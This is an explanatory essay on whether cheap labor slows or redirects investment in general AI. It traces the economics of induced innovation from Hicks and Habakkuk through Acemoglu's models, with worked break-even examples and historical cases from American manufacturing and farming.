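# Whether cheap human labor slows or redirects investment in general AI

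## The claim that cheap labor holds back technology, and how it can be tested

Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether cheap, plentiful labor holds back technology. A machine that replaces workers earns back its price only if those workers cost enough, so where wages are low, firms buy fewer such machines and inventors have less reason to design them. John Hicks published a version of this argument in 1932, and the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk used it in 1962 to explain why technology advanced faster in nineteenth-century America than in Britain. The argument may also apply to general AI, meaning models built to do many kinds of work, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots and agents. If low wages weaken the case for a tomato harvester, they might also weaken the case for software that does office work, or push its makers toward other uses.

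The US vice president, JD Vance, has also made this claim. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025), delivered on 18 March 2025, he told an audience of technology founders that "cheap labor is fundamentally a crutch, and it's a crutch that inhibits innovation." He argued that firms that can cut costs by finding cheaper workers will do that rather than innovate, and that American firms had found such workers by moving factories abroad and hiring immigrants at home. As evidence, he cited countries "from Canada to the UK" that had brought in large amounts of cheap labor and then seen their productivity (output per hour of work) stagnate. He also mentioned the argument that a higher minimum wage at McDonald's means more ordering kiosks, and said it was good for companies to innovate without cheap labor. His remedies were tariffs, a crackdown on illegal immigration,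 tax cuts and cheaper energy. His position has since hardened. In October 2026, according to IANS's *Vance warns of tariffs over US job losses* (2026), he warned that companies could face steep tariffs if they moved American jobs overseas or replaced US workers with legal immigrants.

In the same speech, Vance also said that places that do the manufacturing become good at design. This claim does not depend on Chinese wages being lower than American ones, so it needs its own evidence.

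There is also a reasonable argument that abundant labor helps technology advance. Acemoglu (2010) notes in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* that scarce labor shrinks both the workforce that could use a new technology and the profits of the firms that would pay for it, which is why most standard growth models imply that scarcity slows technology down. His own answer depends on whether the technology lowers or raises what one more worker adds to output. According to *How Do Immigration and Technological Growth Affect One Another?*, a research review from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, low-skilled immigrants helped the factory system spread across the United States by filling the simple, specialized jobs that factories created between 1820 and 1920.

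More people may also mean more inventors. Everyone can use the same idea, so a larger population can produce more ideas without having to divide them up. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, found that among societies with no technological contact, those that started with more people had faster technological change. This evidence covers very long stretches of history and bears only loosely on what a change in wages does within a decade. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda write in *Precocious Albion* that in simple models, low wages mean high profits and therefore faster accumulation of capital, the machines and buildings that firms invest in. Those models take technology as given, so they describe how much equipment firms can afford and leave out invention.

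Bryan Caplan, an economist who favors open borders, accepts Vance's premise but rejects his conclusion. In Bet On It's *Immigration, Innovation, and Half-Truths*, he argues that inventive talent is finite, so a society with plenty of cheap labor should use that talent on whatever is scarce. On this view, forcing wages up to get more robots is like breaking a window to get a better one, and cheap labor redirects invention without slowing overall progress. Caplan gives no measurements, and it is an empirical question whether engineers who stop working on fruit-picking robots go on to do something more valuable.

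### Adoption and invention, pace and direction

These people are partly arguing about different things, because "innovation" can mean several things, including adoption, when a firm starts to use an existing technology, and invention, when someone creates a new one. For example, in a 2008 book that the website Open Borders quotes at length, Mark Krikorian makes much the same argument as Vance and describes a method of drying grapes on the vine that Australian farmers developed from the 1950s, when they had no large supply of foreign farm labor. The method needs far fewer workers at harvest and can raise yields by up to 200 percent. Half a century later, growers used it for less than a third of California's raisin crop, and Krikorian blames cheap immigrant labor for the delay. If he is right, cheap labor slowed adoption in California but did not prevent the invention in Australia.

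The pace of technology, meaning how fast it improves overall, is also different from its direction, meaning which kinds of work the improvements serve. Vance's claim is mostly about pace, and Caplan's is about direction. A finding that labor shortages produce more harvesting machines fits both claims, so much of the evidence people cite for one side doesn't count against the other.

Whether labor is cheap depends on unit labor cost, the wage divided by output per hour, because that is what an employer compares with the price of a machine. A packer on $20 an hour who fills 10 boxes costs $2 a box. A packer on $30 who fills 20 costs $1.50 a box, so the higher-paid packer is harder for a machine to undercut. The English writer Arthur Young made this point in 1790, in a remark that Kelly and colleagues quote: "labour is generally in reality the cheapest where it is nominally the dearest". A low-wage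 country may therefore have expensive labor, and a study that uses only hourly wages can get the sign of the effect wrong.

### When a machine pays

The adoption decision comes down to a line of arithmetic. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *r* the machine's running cost for each hour of human work it replaces, *h* the number of hours it replaces in a year, and *F* its fixed cost per year, which the firm pays however much it uses the machine. The machine pays if

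(*w* − *r*) × *h* > *F*

The left side is what the firm saves in a year. Rearranging gives the break-even wage, *r* + *F*/*h*, above which the machine is cheaper than the workers.

Whether a machine saves a firm money depends on how much work it replaces as well as on wages. Suppose a machine costs $6 an hour to run, plus a fixed $20,000 a year. If it replaces 2,000 hours of work a year, roughly one full-time job, the fixed cost comes to $10 an hour and the break-even wage is $16. If it replaces 20,000 hours, the fixed cost falls to $1 an hour and the break-even wage to $7. One tractor could hardly do the work of ten people all year, but software can, because a firm can run many copies of it at once.

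If the wage falls from $18 to $14, the small firm no longer buys the machine, but the large firm still does. Cheap labor delays adoption only where it pushes the wage below the break-even point, so the same wage cut can have a large effect in one industry and none in another. Cheaper machines lower the break-even wage. If the running cost drops from $6 to $1, the break-even wage falls to $11 for the small firm and $2 for the large one, and both buy at $14.

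Worker productivity affects the break-even wage in the same way. If the small firm's workers got twice as much done in an hour, the machine would replace only 1,000 hours of labor, at a running cost of $12 per hour replaced, and the break-even wage would double to $32.

The split between fixed and running costs is especially sharp for AI. Training a model is a one-time cost, while running it adds a cost with each use. Danial Lashkari, an economist at MIT FutureTech, says in MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms' automation efforts worth the investment* that AI has a substantial training cost "that doesn't rise with scale of production". Lashkari and three colleagues studied computer vision, software that interprets images, which a firm usually has to adapt to its own task. They found that large enterprises were far more likely than small ones to adopt it early, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

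A company that trains a general model can spread the training cost over customers everywhere, so wages in any one town or country matter to it only in proportion to the business it expects there. Cheap local labor could therefore keep local firms from buying AI but have little effect on the decision to build it.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Vance's evidence from Canada and the UK is a correlation, and correlations on this subject are easy to find for either side. *Assessing J.D. Vance's Claims About Immigration and Economic Growth* (Gattuso, 2025), a fact-check of a related post by the vice president, gives several. The immigrant share of the US population rose from 4.7 percent in 1970 to 14.3 percent in 2023, while real output per person more than doubled. But between 2010 and 2019, output per person grew by 10.5 percent in Japan, which had little immigration, compared with 8.7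 percent in Canada and 9.9 percent in Australia, which had a lot. Neither comparison shows how immigration affects growth, because growth may also drive migration, as people move toward growing economies and leave shrinking ones. Average productivity can also mislead. If newcomers produce less per hour than the people already there, the average falls when they arrive, even though nobody has become less productive and no firm has given up a machine.

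One standard way to test the claim is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing for some people or places but not others, so that its effect can be isolated. The Center for Growth and Opportunity cites one from the Northern Great Plains, where farming conditions were nearly identical on both sides of the US–Canada border. After the two countries' immigration policies diverged in the 1920s, American farmers adopted more tractors and Canadian farmers hired more immigrants.

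Difference-in-differences estimates an event's effect by subtracting the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed group. If tractors per hundred farms rose from 10 to 40 on the exposed side of a border and from 10 to 25 on the other (invented numbers), the estimated effect would be 15 more tractors per hundred farms. This assumes that both sides would have changed by the same amount without the event.

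An instrumental variable is something that shifts the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause, so researchers can use just the variation it produces. *Immigration, Innovation, and Growth* (Terry, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) uses one because migrants may choose counties that are already thriving. It combines the ancestry of each US county's population, which varies partly by historical accident, with the number of migrants then arriving from each country. Immigration isolated this way raised local innovation and wages within five years. This is evidence against a blanket claim that immigration is bad for innovation, but weaker evidence against Vance's claim about *cheap* labor, because the estimate covers all immigration, including engineers.

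Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. ITIF's *Immigration and Innovation* (2025), which argues Vance's side, cites an estimate that if less low-skilled immigration raised wages by 10 percent, capital per worker would rise by 18 percent, an elasticity of 1.8. That is a large response, but it comes from a hypothetical wage rise, not an observed one.

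Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2022) tested the kiosk example directly in *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, using wages and Big Mac prices from almost every McDonald's in the United States between 2016 and 2020. Restaurants where the minimum wage went up did not adopt touch-screen ordering any faster. They raised prices, with an elasticity of 0.2, so a 10 percent wage increase raised the price of a Big Mac by about 2 percent. The study covers one chain and one machine, and other employers may well behave differently. But it shows that a firm can pass the cost of higher wages on to customers without changing how it works, an option the adoption arithmetic leaves out.

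### What would count as evidence

To show that cheap labor *slows adoption*, a researcher needs a machine that was already on sale, a change in labor supply with an outside cause, and firms that then adopted the machine later than similar firms elsewhere, or dropped it. Britain's car washes come close to meeting these conditions. Automatic washes have declined while hand car washes have multiplied, and Gattuso quotes a 2024 report from the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, that treats this as a sign that migration is replacing investment. But without a comparison group, nobody can say how many automatic washes would have closed anyway.

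Showing that cheap labor *slows invention* is much harder, because the total has to fall. Suppose that 50 engineers work on tomato machines and 50 on lettuce machines, and that tomato workers then become scarce. Ten engineers switch from lettuce to tomatoes, leaving 60 on tomatoes and 40 on lettuce. A comparison of the two crops shows a gap of 20, but there are still 100 engineers at work, so the scarcity only *redirects* invention. A researcher who sees only the gap can't tell whether the total has changed. That takes a count of all the invention the shock could have affected, including in fields that seem unrelated.

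Another check, which Vipul Naik proposes on Open Borders, is whether a machine developed because of a labor shortage later spreads to places without one. Cash machines did, so he counts them as a real advance. Japan's expensive cleaning robots mostly did not, so he calls them an adjustment to local conditions. This check is useful but rough, since a machine can also spread because it became cheaper or because wages elsewhere caught up.

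A study can show that wages have no effect on whether firms buy a machine only if wages changed, the change was near the break-even point, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect large enough to matter. If the firms studied would have bought the machine at either wage, the study will find no effect, but this is little evidence about firms near the break-even point.

Comparing regions or firms can show whether labor costs affect who uses general AI, but not whether they affect the pace of investment in building it. A small number of companies build the most capable models and sell them across much of the world, so no one can observe how much those companies would have invested if wages had been different. Evidence about the pace of investment has to come from less direct sources, such as what the companies spend, who they expect to pay them, and how much of that expected revenue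 depends on what human workers cost.

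## 1932 to 1975: Hicks, Habakkuk and the first objections

Hicks made the first careful statement of the idea in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his 1932 book *The Theory of Wages*. He wrote that a change in the relative prices of labor, capital and other inputs spurs invention "directed to economising the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". Economists now call this induced innovation.

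When labor becomes more expensive, firms can make more of the goods that need little labor, adopt known methods that were unprofitable at the old wage, or search for new methods. Hicks thought that adopting known methods would often just mean machines spreading to firms that could not afford them before.

Hicks's evidence for the search was weak. He noticed that inventions seem to save labor far more often than capital, and considered two other explanations for this. One was that labor-saving machines get noticed more because they cause more trouble, and the other was that the physics of the previous two centuries happened to suit machinery. He found neither convincing. He argued instead that capital in Europe had grown faster than the workforce for centuries, making labor steadily more expensive. But he also had to assume that inventions not prompted by price changes, which he called "autonomous",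 save labor and capital about equally often. If scientific progress favors machinery for reasons unrelated to wages, most inventions will save labor whatever workers cost, and Hicks admitted that such a bias could last a long time.

This is mostly a claim about direction. By the same logic, cheap labor and expensive capital should prompt inventions that save capital, such as radio, Hicks's standard example. One passage also suggests an effect on pace. A rise in wages may push a firm to look for a new method, and the firm may find one that would have been profitable even at the old wage. Cheap labor could leave such methods undiscovered, which would be a real loss, though Hicks thought they were "perhaps not very common".

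### Salter's objection

In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter objected that employers want to cut total cost rather than labor cost in particular. When wages rise, he wrote, "any advance that reduces total cost is welcome", whether it saves labor or capital. The agricultural economists Hayami and Ruttan explain the reasoning in *Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development* (1971). A competitive firm buys each input until the last unit is worth what it costs. Another dollar spent on labor then brings in as much as another dollar spent on machines, so the firm has no reason to prefer saving one over the other.

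Salter was right about what employers want, but his conclusion fails if a firm has to choose between lines of research. Hayami and Ruttan rely here on an argument that Ahmad published in 1966. Suppose making a chair takes 10 hours of labor and 10 hours of machine time, and machine time costs $10 an hour. For the same research budget, the firm's engineers can develop a method that needs only 6 hours of labor or one that needs only 6 hours of machine time. At a wage of $20 an hour, the first method saves $80 a chair and the second saves $40. At a wage of $5, the first saves only $20 and the second still saves $40. The wage therefore determines which method the firm develops, even though the firm cares only about total cost.

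In this example, cheap labor shifts the firm's research toward saving machine time, as Hicks would expect. It also cuts the best available saving from $80 to $40, so the firm may do less research overall. Economists have since worked out formal conditions for when that happens. Ahmad's argument also depends on the two methods costing about the same to develop. If the labor-saving method is much harder to develop, high wages may not be enough to make anyone try it.

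Part of the dispute is about what to call an invention. Salter treated every design that engineers could draw up using existing science as already available, so he would have called the choice between the two chair-making methods substitution, whereas Hicks would have called it invention.

### Why America had the better gun factories

Habakkuk's 1962 argument built on a 1946 article by Erwin Rothbarth. America had far more land per person than Britain, so a worker could do well by farming, and factory owners had to pay enough to compete. An owner who wanted to expand also had to draw people away from distant farms, at rising wages. American manufacturers therefore replaced workers with machines sooner than British ones did, and went on to improve the machines faster. (Britain is the cheap-labor country in this comparison, although Robert Allen later argued that high British wages explain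 the Industrial Revolution.)

Much of the evidence came from British visitors. American exhibits at London's Crystal Palace in 1851 surprised people who thought of the United States as primitive. Two years later Joseph Whitworth, the world's leading maker of machine tools, toured American factories with other commissioners. He reported to Parliament that Americans used machines wherever practicable, and attributed this to scarce, expensive labor. The speed of American gun-making impressed the British government so much that it sent a committee to the United States to buy the machines. Habakkuk also cited estimates that American wages were a third to a half higher than British ones.

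These witnesses were experts, but they described the best American factories, and only in some industries. Habakkuk wrote that the English were still ahead in most fields of technology in the 1850s. The pattern was mixed even within one industry. According to James and Skinner (1984), in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*, the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, had 1.07 looms per worker in 1850, against 0.76 in the United Kingdom, but only 34.5 spindles per worker, against 63.4. Weavers at Lowell earned more than spinners, so the mills may have mechanized where wages were highest. However, British mills less often combined spinning and weaving, which distorts the comparison.

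### Capital was dear as well

Temin (1966), in *Labor Scarcity and the Problem of American Industrial Efficiency in the 1850's*, raised the most damaging objection. He separated the claim that Americans used more machines per worker from the claim that they improved their machines faster, and used a simple model to test the first. Abundant land draws workers to farms and makes factory labor scarce. If factory owners respond by installing more machines per worker, each additional machine adds less to output, so the return on capital should fall. With the same technology available to both countries, American interest rates should then have been lower than British ones, but they were higher. Temin concluded that American factories were short of capital, and that although labor was expensive, machines were even more so.

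James and Skinner's estimates support him on interest rates. After allowing for expected inflation, they put American rates an average of 1.61 percentage points above British ones between 1821 and 1860. The economic historian Alexander Field estimated that American manufacturing had much less capital per worker than British manufacturing. Defenders of Habakkuk, including Robert Fogel, showed that extra machines per worker were still possible in more complicated models, but that is weak evidence that American manufacturers had them.

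James and Skinner tried to reconcile the visitors' reports with the interest rates. They grouped the industries in which the visitors had admired American machinery, such as guns, clocks, furniture, nails and farm tools. These made up only 7 percent of manufacturing output and paid workers $329 a year, compared with $237 elsewhere, because they relied on skilled labor. James and Skinner used the 1850 census to estimate how easily each group could swap one input for another, built a model of the American economy, and then ran it with Britain's land, labor and capital. The simulated Britain had less capital per worker than America in the admired industries ($413 compared with $539) but more in all other manufacturing ($848 compared with $559). The American lead in the admired industries disappears if every input is equally easy to swap for every other.

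Cheap natural resources drive the result more than expensive labor does. American woodworking machines saved labor but wasted wood, so they were profitable where wood was cheap and made less sense in England. Water and steam power also cost less in America. When James and Skinner gave their model of the American economy as little land as Britain had, wages barely changed. So Habakkuk may have been right that abundant land encouraged machinery but wrong about the reason. Anyone who took the American case as proof that expensive labor leads to mechanization would then overestimate the effect of a tighter labor market in a country without cheap wood and power.

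The later nineteenth century also fits the labor-scarcity explanation poorly. Capital per worker in American manufacturing rose from slightly below the British level in 1880 to well above it in 1890 ($1,535 against $1,176), although Habakkuk suggested that heavier immigration after the 1840s weakened the case for investing in machines. Immigration may have slowed the rise, but it did not prevent it.

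### Learning on the machines already in use

Paul David explained in 1975 how an early choice of machines could have lasting effects. Firms learn mostly by using and adjusting the methods they already have, so a firm that picks a machine-heavy method because of current prices gets better at machine-heavy production, while a firm that hires more workers gets better at organizing workers. This answers much of Salter's objection, because nobody has to set out to invent something that saves labor. Following Nathan Rosenberg, David also gave natural resources a large role in the first choice, because in America they were used together with capital.

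David's account strengthens the cheap-labor argument in one respect. If machine-heavy methods have more room for improvement, a country that starts with cheap labor improves more slowly as well as in a different direction, and a later rise in wages won't make up for the missed years of practice. James and Skinner think this kind of learning explains how America overtook Britain in capital per worker, but their model doesn't test it because it holds technology fixed. They cite evidence that capital and natural resources went together in American manufacturing in every census from 1850 to 1900. This fits David's starting point but doesn't measure how fast anybody learned.

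### A spinning machine in China

According to Acemoglu's summary, Mark Elvin argued in 1972 that the Chinese had a sophisticated spinning wheel for hemp in the fourteenth century but later abandoned it and never used it for cotton, largely because labor was so cheap and abundant that the machine was unprofitable. This is a claim about adoption, since the machine had already been invented. If Elvin is right, cheap labor can make people give up a technology they already have, which is a stronger effect than delaying its arrival.

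Elvin's case may be an example of cheap labor discouraging the use of machines, but it is a weak test of that mechanism. Hemp fibers are long, while cotton fibers are short and have to be drawn out as they are twisted, so a machine that worked for hemp may have been no use for cotton without a further invention. Chinese spinners might have had no cotton machine to buy at any wage. The argument also requires a change over time. If the hemp machine was once profitable, labor must have become cheaper relative to the machine before people gave it up, and showing this takes wages and machine prices from both periods. Without them, a rise in the price of hemp or a move by consumers from hemp cloth to cotton would explain the machine's disappearance just as well.

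### Land in Japan, labor in America

Farming offers a better comparison. Hayami and Ruttan, in *Factor Prices And Technical Change In Agricultural Development*, a paper published in 1970, compared the United States and Japan from 1880 to 1960. American farmers had plenty of land and few workers, and Japanese farmers the reverse. The two economists argued that each country developed technology to save whatever it was short of. In America this meant machines, which let one worker farm more land. In Japan it meant better seeds and more fertilizer, which got more rice out of each hectare. These are the figures from the 1971 paper by Hayami and Ruttan:

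| | US 1880 | US 1960 | Japan 1880 | Japan 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arable land per male worker (hectares) | 10 | 46 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Power per male worker (horsepower) | 1.8 | 40.9 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Fertilizer per hectare (kilograms) | 1.5 | 41.6 | 13 | 260 |
| Output per male worker (1880 = 100) | 100 | 680 | 100 | 453 |
| Output per hectare (1880 = 100) | 100 | 143 | 100 | 280 |
| Output per unit of all inputs (1880 = 100) | 100 | 179 | 100 | 229 |
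| Total output (1880 = 100) | 100 | 340 | 100 | 358 |

Total farm output grew at almost the same rate in Japan and America, but output per unit of all inputs grew faster in Japan. By 1920 this second measure had nearly doubled in Japan and had risen by about 5 percent in America. Cheap labor does not seem to have held back Japanese farming as a whole, and Japan is the clearest early case of cheap labor redirecting technology without slowing it. Output per worker did grow more slowly in Japan, so someone judging by that measure alone could still call this a slowdown. Nobody can observe how Japan would have done with fewer farm workers, or how much it gained by starting further behind.

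The Japanese route depended on new seeds as well as cheap fertilizer. Hayami (1969), in *Resource Endowments and Technological Change in Agriculture*, compares how rice varieties responded to extra nitrogen. Of two traditional varieties from East Pakistan, one produced fewer than 8 more pounds of rice per extra pound of nitrogen, and the other produced less rice and more straw. Three varieties bred by Japanese experiment stations produced 24 to 30 more pounds of rice. A farmer with traditional seeds had little reason to buy more fertilizer, however cheap it became.

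Prices alone did not produce those seeds. In the early 1960s fertilizer was cheaper relative to rice in Southeast Asia than it had been in Japan around 1900, but Southeast Asian yields had hardly risen. Hayami and Ruttan attributed this to a lack of research institutions. In their account, farmers press public research stations for ways to save the scarce input, and the stations respond, partly because scientists win recognition for solving urgent problems. Without such stations, prices can have little effect for decades.

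Their statistical test used observations at five-year intervals. In the United States, changes in the prices of land and machinery relative to wages accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in land and horsepower per worker. In Japan the same relationship was much weaker. They argued that the changes in how farmers worked were too large to come from swapping inputs within a fixed technology, so prices must have induced new technology. This is plausible but not conclusive, because wages and machinery use both rose over most of these eighty years, and two rising series will match closely whether or not one causes the other. Causation can also run the other way, since better and cheaper tractors lower the price of machinery relative to wages.

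### The challenge to the American half

Olmstead and Rhode (1993), in *Induced Innovation in American Agriculture*, tested the induced innovation hypothesis again on US state and regional data for 1880 to 1980 and found no support for it. Regional data make a harder test than one national series because land and labor were scarce to different degrees across the country, so the hypothesis predicts that technology would have moved in a different direction in each region.

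Olmstead and Rhode's later book, *Creating Abundance*, disputes the view that American farming advanced mainly through machinery. They write that everywhere they looked, they found "biological innovations transforming American agriculture", in wheat, corn, cotton, tobacco and fruit. The older view relied on the fact that American output per hectare did not grow before the 1930s. It fell by more than a quarter between 1880 and 1920. But farmers were moving onto new land and wearing out the old, and Hayami himself noted how quickly soils in the Great Plains lost their fertility. Under those conditions farmers may need a stream of new varieties just to keep yields from falling further, so flat yields are poor evidence that nobody was improving the seeds.

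If Americans were improving seeds and machines at the same time, then expensive labor did not turn them away from saving land, and the simple contrast with Japan no longer holds. Expensive labor may instead have led them to develop machines in addition to the biological work, which is closer to Habakkuk's claim about pace. Or prices may have steered American inventors much less than previously thought. The regional results favor the second view.

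*Testing the induced innovation hypothesis using cointegration analysis* found little support for induced innovation in later data, from American farming between 1948 and 1983. Because two series can rise together without being related, it used a method that checks whether they keep returning to a stable relationship. But a test that uses only input prices can miss the effect, because it leaves out the cost of research. If it became harder to find ways to save labor just as labor became more expensive, the two changes would have opposite effects and the data would show no link.

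## 1998 to 2018: Models of when labor scarcity speeds invention and when it slows it

Habakkuk and his critics argued for decades without stating precisely when scarce labor should speed up technology. Between 1998 and 2018, economists developed models that specify the conditions. The models give mostly similar results for the direction of invention, but their results for its pace depend on what kind of technology inventors are improving.

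### Machines that replace workers task by task

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modeled inventions that reduce the labor a firm needs but increase the capital it needs. In the model, firms adopt them only in countries with high productivity, which makes those countries even more productive and widens the gap with poorer ones.

The rule for a single task is the break-even wage in another form. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, write it as

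*R* × *k*(*j*) ≤ *w*

where *k*(*j*) is the capital that goes into a machine for task *j*, *R* is the yearly cost of a unit of capital and *w* is the wage. A firm hands task *j* to a machine if the machine costs no more than the worker. The new part is that wages also depend on how many tasks machines already do.

Suppose that all production consists of three equally important tasks, and that a worker does one unit of any of them in an hour. Machines can do the tasks for $5, $12 and $40 a unit. *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira 2005) uses a production formula in which competition keeps the product of the three unit costs at a fixed level that depends on how productive the economy is. Let that level be 1,000. If people do everything, the wage is $10 an hour, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. At that wage, the $5 machine is worth buying. Once firms have bought it, 5 × *w* × *w* = 1,000, so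 the wage rises to $14.14, which makes the $12 machine worth buying too. The wage then rises to $16.67. The $40 machine is still too expensive, so automation stops there.

In a less productive country, the fixed level might be 64. Workers there earn $4 an hour, so the $5 machine would cost more than it saves, and firms don't adopt it. The first country started out 2.5 times as productive (10 against 4), but its workers end up earning 4.2 times as much.

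The example strongly supports the claim that cheap labor holds back machines in poor countries, but the number of workers plays no part in it. If firms can get as much capital as they like at the same price, doubling the workforce leaves the wage at $16.67, and firms buy twice as many machines. Labor is cheap in the second country because the country is unproductive, so having fewer workers would not make the $5 machine profitable.

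The number of workers affects how much firms use machines if capital takes time to build up. In Zeira's 2005 model, a country has to save to buy its machines. A sudden increase in workers leaves less capital per worker, so wages fall relative to the cost of capital and firms use machines for fewer tasks until saving catches up. The long-run growth rate does not depend on the number of workers, so a single wave of immigration causes only a temporary slowdown.

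The 2005 model also covers invention. Zeira assumes that inventing a machine costs nothing, so that someone invents it as soon as firms would buy it. Growth then depends on the demand for inventions. When mechanization keeps going, output grows at the rate

*g* = *a* / (*b* × (1 + *ρ*)) − 1

where *a* is the economy's productivity, *b* is an average of what the machines for all the tasks cost, and *ρ* measures people's impatience to consume now and not later. If *a*/*b* is 1.5 and *ρ* is 0.2, output grows by 25 percent per period, a period being long enough for a machine to wear out. If *a*/*b* is only 1.1, the return on machines is too low to persuade people to keep saving, and mechanization stops partway. In a very unproductive economy it never starts. Low wages can have other causes as well: producers with monopoly power keep more of the income as profit, which lowers wages and slows mechanization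 or halts it.

Assuming that invention is free rules out Caplan's argument. If inventors are never scarce, nobody has to choose between inventing a fruit-picking robot and inventing something else, so the model can't show what people would have invented instead. The model also includes only technical progress that replaces workers. Nakamura and Zeira fault the 1998 version for implying that output grows only because firms use more inputs, and that workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. Neither implication fits the historical record.

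### The price effect and the market-size effect

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, examined the choice that Zeira left out. Inventors can improve technology that works with labor or technology that works with another input, such as capital, and they choose whichever is more profitable. When labor becomes scarcer, what workers produce becomes more expensive, which raises the profit from inventions that help workers produce more (the price effect), but fewer workers are left to use those inventions, which lowers the profit (the market-size effect).

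If half the workers in an economy leave, an invention for workers has half as many users. If the price of what the remaining workers produce rises by 50 percent, the inventor's revenue falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 75 percent of its old level. If the price rises by 150 percent, revenue rises to 0.5 × 2.5 = 125 percent.

How far the price rises depends on how easily the rest of the economy can do without those workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labor when the relative price of the two changes by one percent. If *σ* is high, firms switch to capital and the price hardly moves. If *σ* is low, they can't switch, and the price jumps. In the simplest version of the model the result is

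*A*<sub>L</sub> / *A*<sub>K</sub> = *c* × (*L*/*K*)<sup>*σ* − 1</sup>

Here *A*<sub>L</sub> and *A*<sub>K</sub> measure how productive inventors have made labor and capital, *L* and *K* are the amounts of each, and *c* is a constant. If *σ* is above 1, the market-size effect is larger than the price effect, and inventors improve the abundant input relatively more. If *σ* is below 1, the price effect is larger, and they improve the scarce input relatively more. If *σ* is 1, the two effects cancel. Halving the number of workers halves *A*<sub>L</sub>/*A*<sub>K</sub> when *σ* is 2 and raises it by 41 percent when *σ* is 0.5.

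Making each worker more productive does not always make firms want more workers relative to capital. When *σ* is below 1, a firm with a given set of machines needs only so many workers, so if each one gets more done, the firm needs fewer. Scarce labor therefore leads to technology that relies less on labor whether *σ* is above or below 1, because inventors put less effort into making workers more productive when *σ* is high and more when it is low.

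*Capital and Wages* (Acemoglu 2024) sets out a general version of this result. When the supply of any input rises, inventors adjust technology to make better use of it, whatever the elasticity of substitution. The theory fairly clearly implies that plentiful labor shifts invention toward technology that makes good use of workers and that scarce labor shifts it away, much as Hicks expected.

In the same paper's model, plentiful capital can set off automation without any shortage of workers, so a boom in automation is not necessarily a sign of expensive labor. If technology stays fixed, more capital always raises wages. Once inventors respond, more capital can bring so much automation that wages fall. When people in a country start to save more, the country gets more automation and, at first, lower wages, although wages still grow in the long run.

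None of this settles the pace. A ratio of one kind of invention to another can rise while the total falls.

### When scarcity speeds invention up

Acemoglu took up the pace in his 2010 paper. Let output be *G*(*L*, *t*), where *L* is the number of workers and *t* is the level of technology, and hold all other inputs fixed. Reaching level *t* costs *C*(*t*). Whoever supplies the technology chooses the *t* that makes *G*(*L*, *t*) − *C*(*t*) as large as possible, and so improves it up to the point where a little more *t* adds only as much output as it costs. If the number of workers changes slightly, the chosen *t* changes by

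d*t*/d*L* = *G*<sub>Lt</sub> / (*C*<sub>tt</sub> − *G*<sub>tt</sub>)

The denominator is positive because each improvement in technology costs more than the last without adding more. The fraction's sign therefore depends only on *G*<sub>Lt</sub>, the effect of better technology on what one more worker adds to output.

If *G*<sub>Lt</sub> is negative, the technology is strongly labor-saving, meaning that improving it lowers what one more worker adds to output. Scarce labor encourages such improvements. If *G*<sub>Lt</sub> is positive, the technology is strongly labor-complementary. Improving it raises what one more worker adds, and scarce labor discourages the improvement. This is because when better technology makes an extra worker more valuable, an extra worker also makes better technology more valuable, so losing workers reduces the value of improving the technology.

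Two small examples show both outcomes. In each, labor falls from 1 to 0.5, and technology level *t* costs *t*²/2.

Suppose first that output is *t* × √*L*, where *L* is labor and technology, *t*, multiplies whatever the workers do, as better tools might. One more unit of *t* adds √*L* to output and costs *t*, so the supplier chooses *t* = √*L*. When labor halves from 1 to 0.5, *t* falls from 1 to 0.707 and output falls from 1 to 0.5. If *t* had stayed at 1, output would have fallen only to 0.707, so the weaker technology makes the loss of workers more damaging.

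Now suppose that output is 2 × √(*L* + *t*), so a unit of technology does the same job as a unit of labor, as a machine that replaces workers might. One more unit of *t* adds 1/√(*L* + *t*), so the supplier chooses the *t* at which *t* × √(*L* + *t*) = 1. When *L* falls from 1 to 0.5, *t* rises from 0.755 to 0.858, so losing workers increases technology by 14 percent.

Most standard growth models resemble the *t* × √*L* example. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas function, in which labor's share of income stays constant. Acemoglu shows that if better technology does not change that share, it is always strongly labor-complementary, so scarce labor always discourages it. This may be one reason growth theorists paid little attention to Habakkuk's idea.

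Other formulas allow strongly labor-saving technology, but only under certain conditions. Technology that makes capital more productive can't be strongly labor-saving if doubling both labor and capital doubles output. There has to be another input in limited supply, such as land, and capital has to be a good substitute for labor. Technology that makes *workers* more productive can be strongly labor-saving if capital is a poor substitute for them. With labor and capital as the only inputs, the condition is

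labor's income / capital's income < (1 − *σ*) / *σ*

If labor receives two-thirds of all income, the left side is 2, so *σ* must be below one-third. That is a strict condition for a whole economy, though a single firm or occupation may meet it.

Machines that take over tasks from workers, as in Zeira's models, come closest to Habakkuk's idea. Acemoglu finds that such machines tend to be strongly labor-saving, because the workers they replace crowd into the remaining tasks, where each worker then adds less. But the machines also increase total output, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do, and in his basic model either effect can be larger. Adding a fixed input such as land makes the technology strongly labor-saving in every case.

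### Why perfect competition gives no gain

The rise from 0.755 to 0.858 is hard to call an advance. If many small firms choose their own technology and none benefits from what the others do, they could have chosen 0.858 before the workers left. They chose 0.755 because it was more profitable. With all the workers still there, moving to 0.858 would have raised output from 2.649 to 2.726 and the cost of technology from 0.285 to 0.368, so output minus that cost would have fallen by about 0.3 percent.

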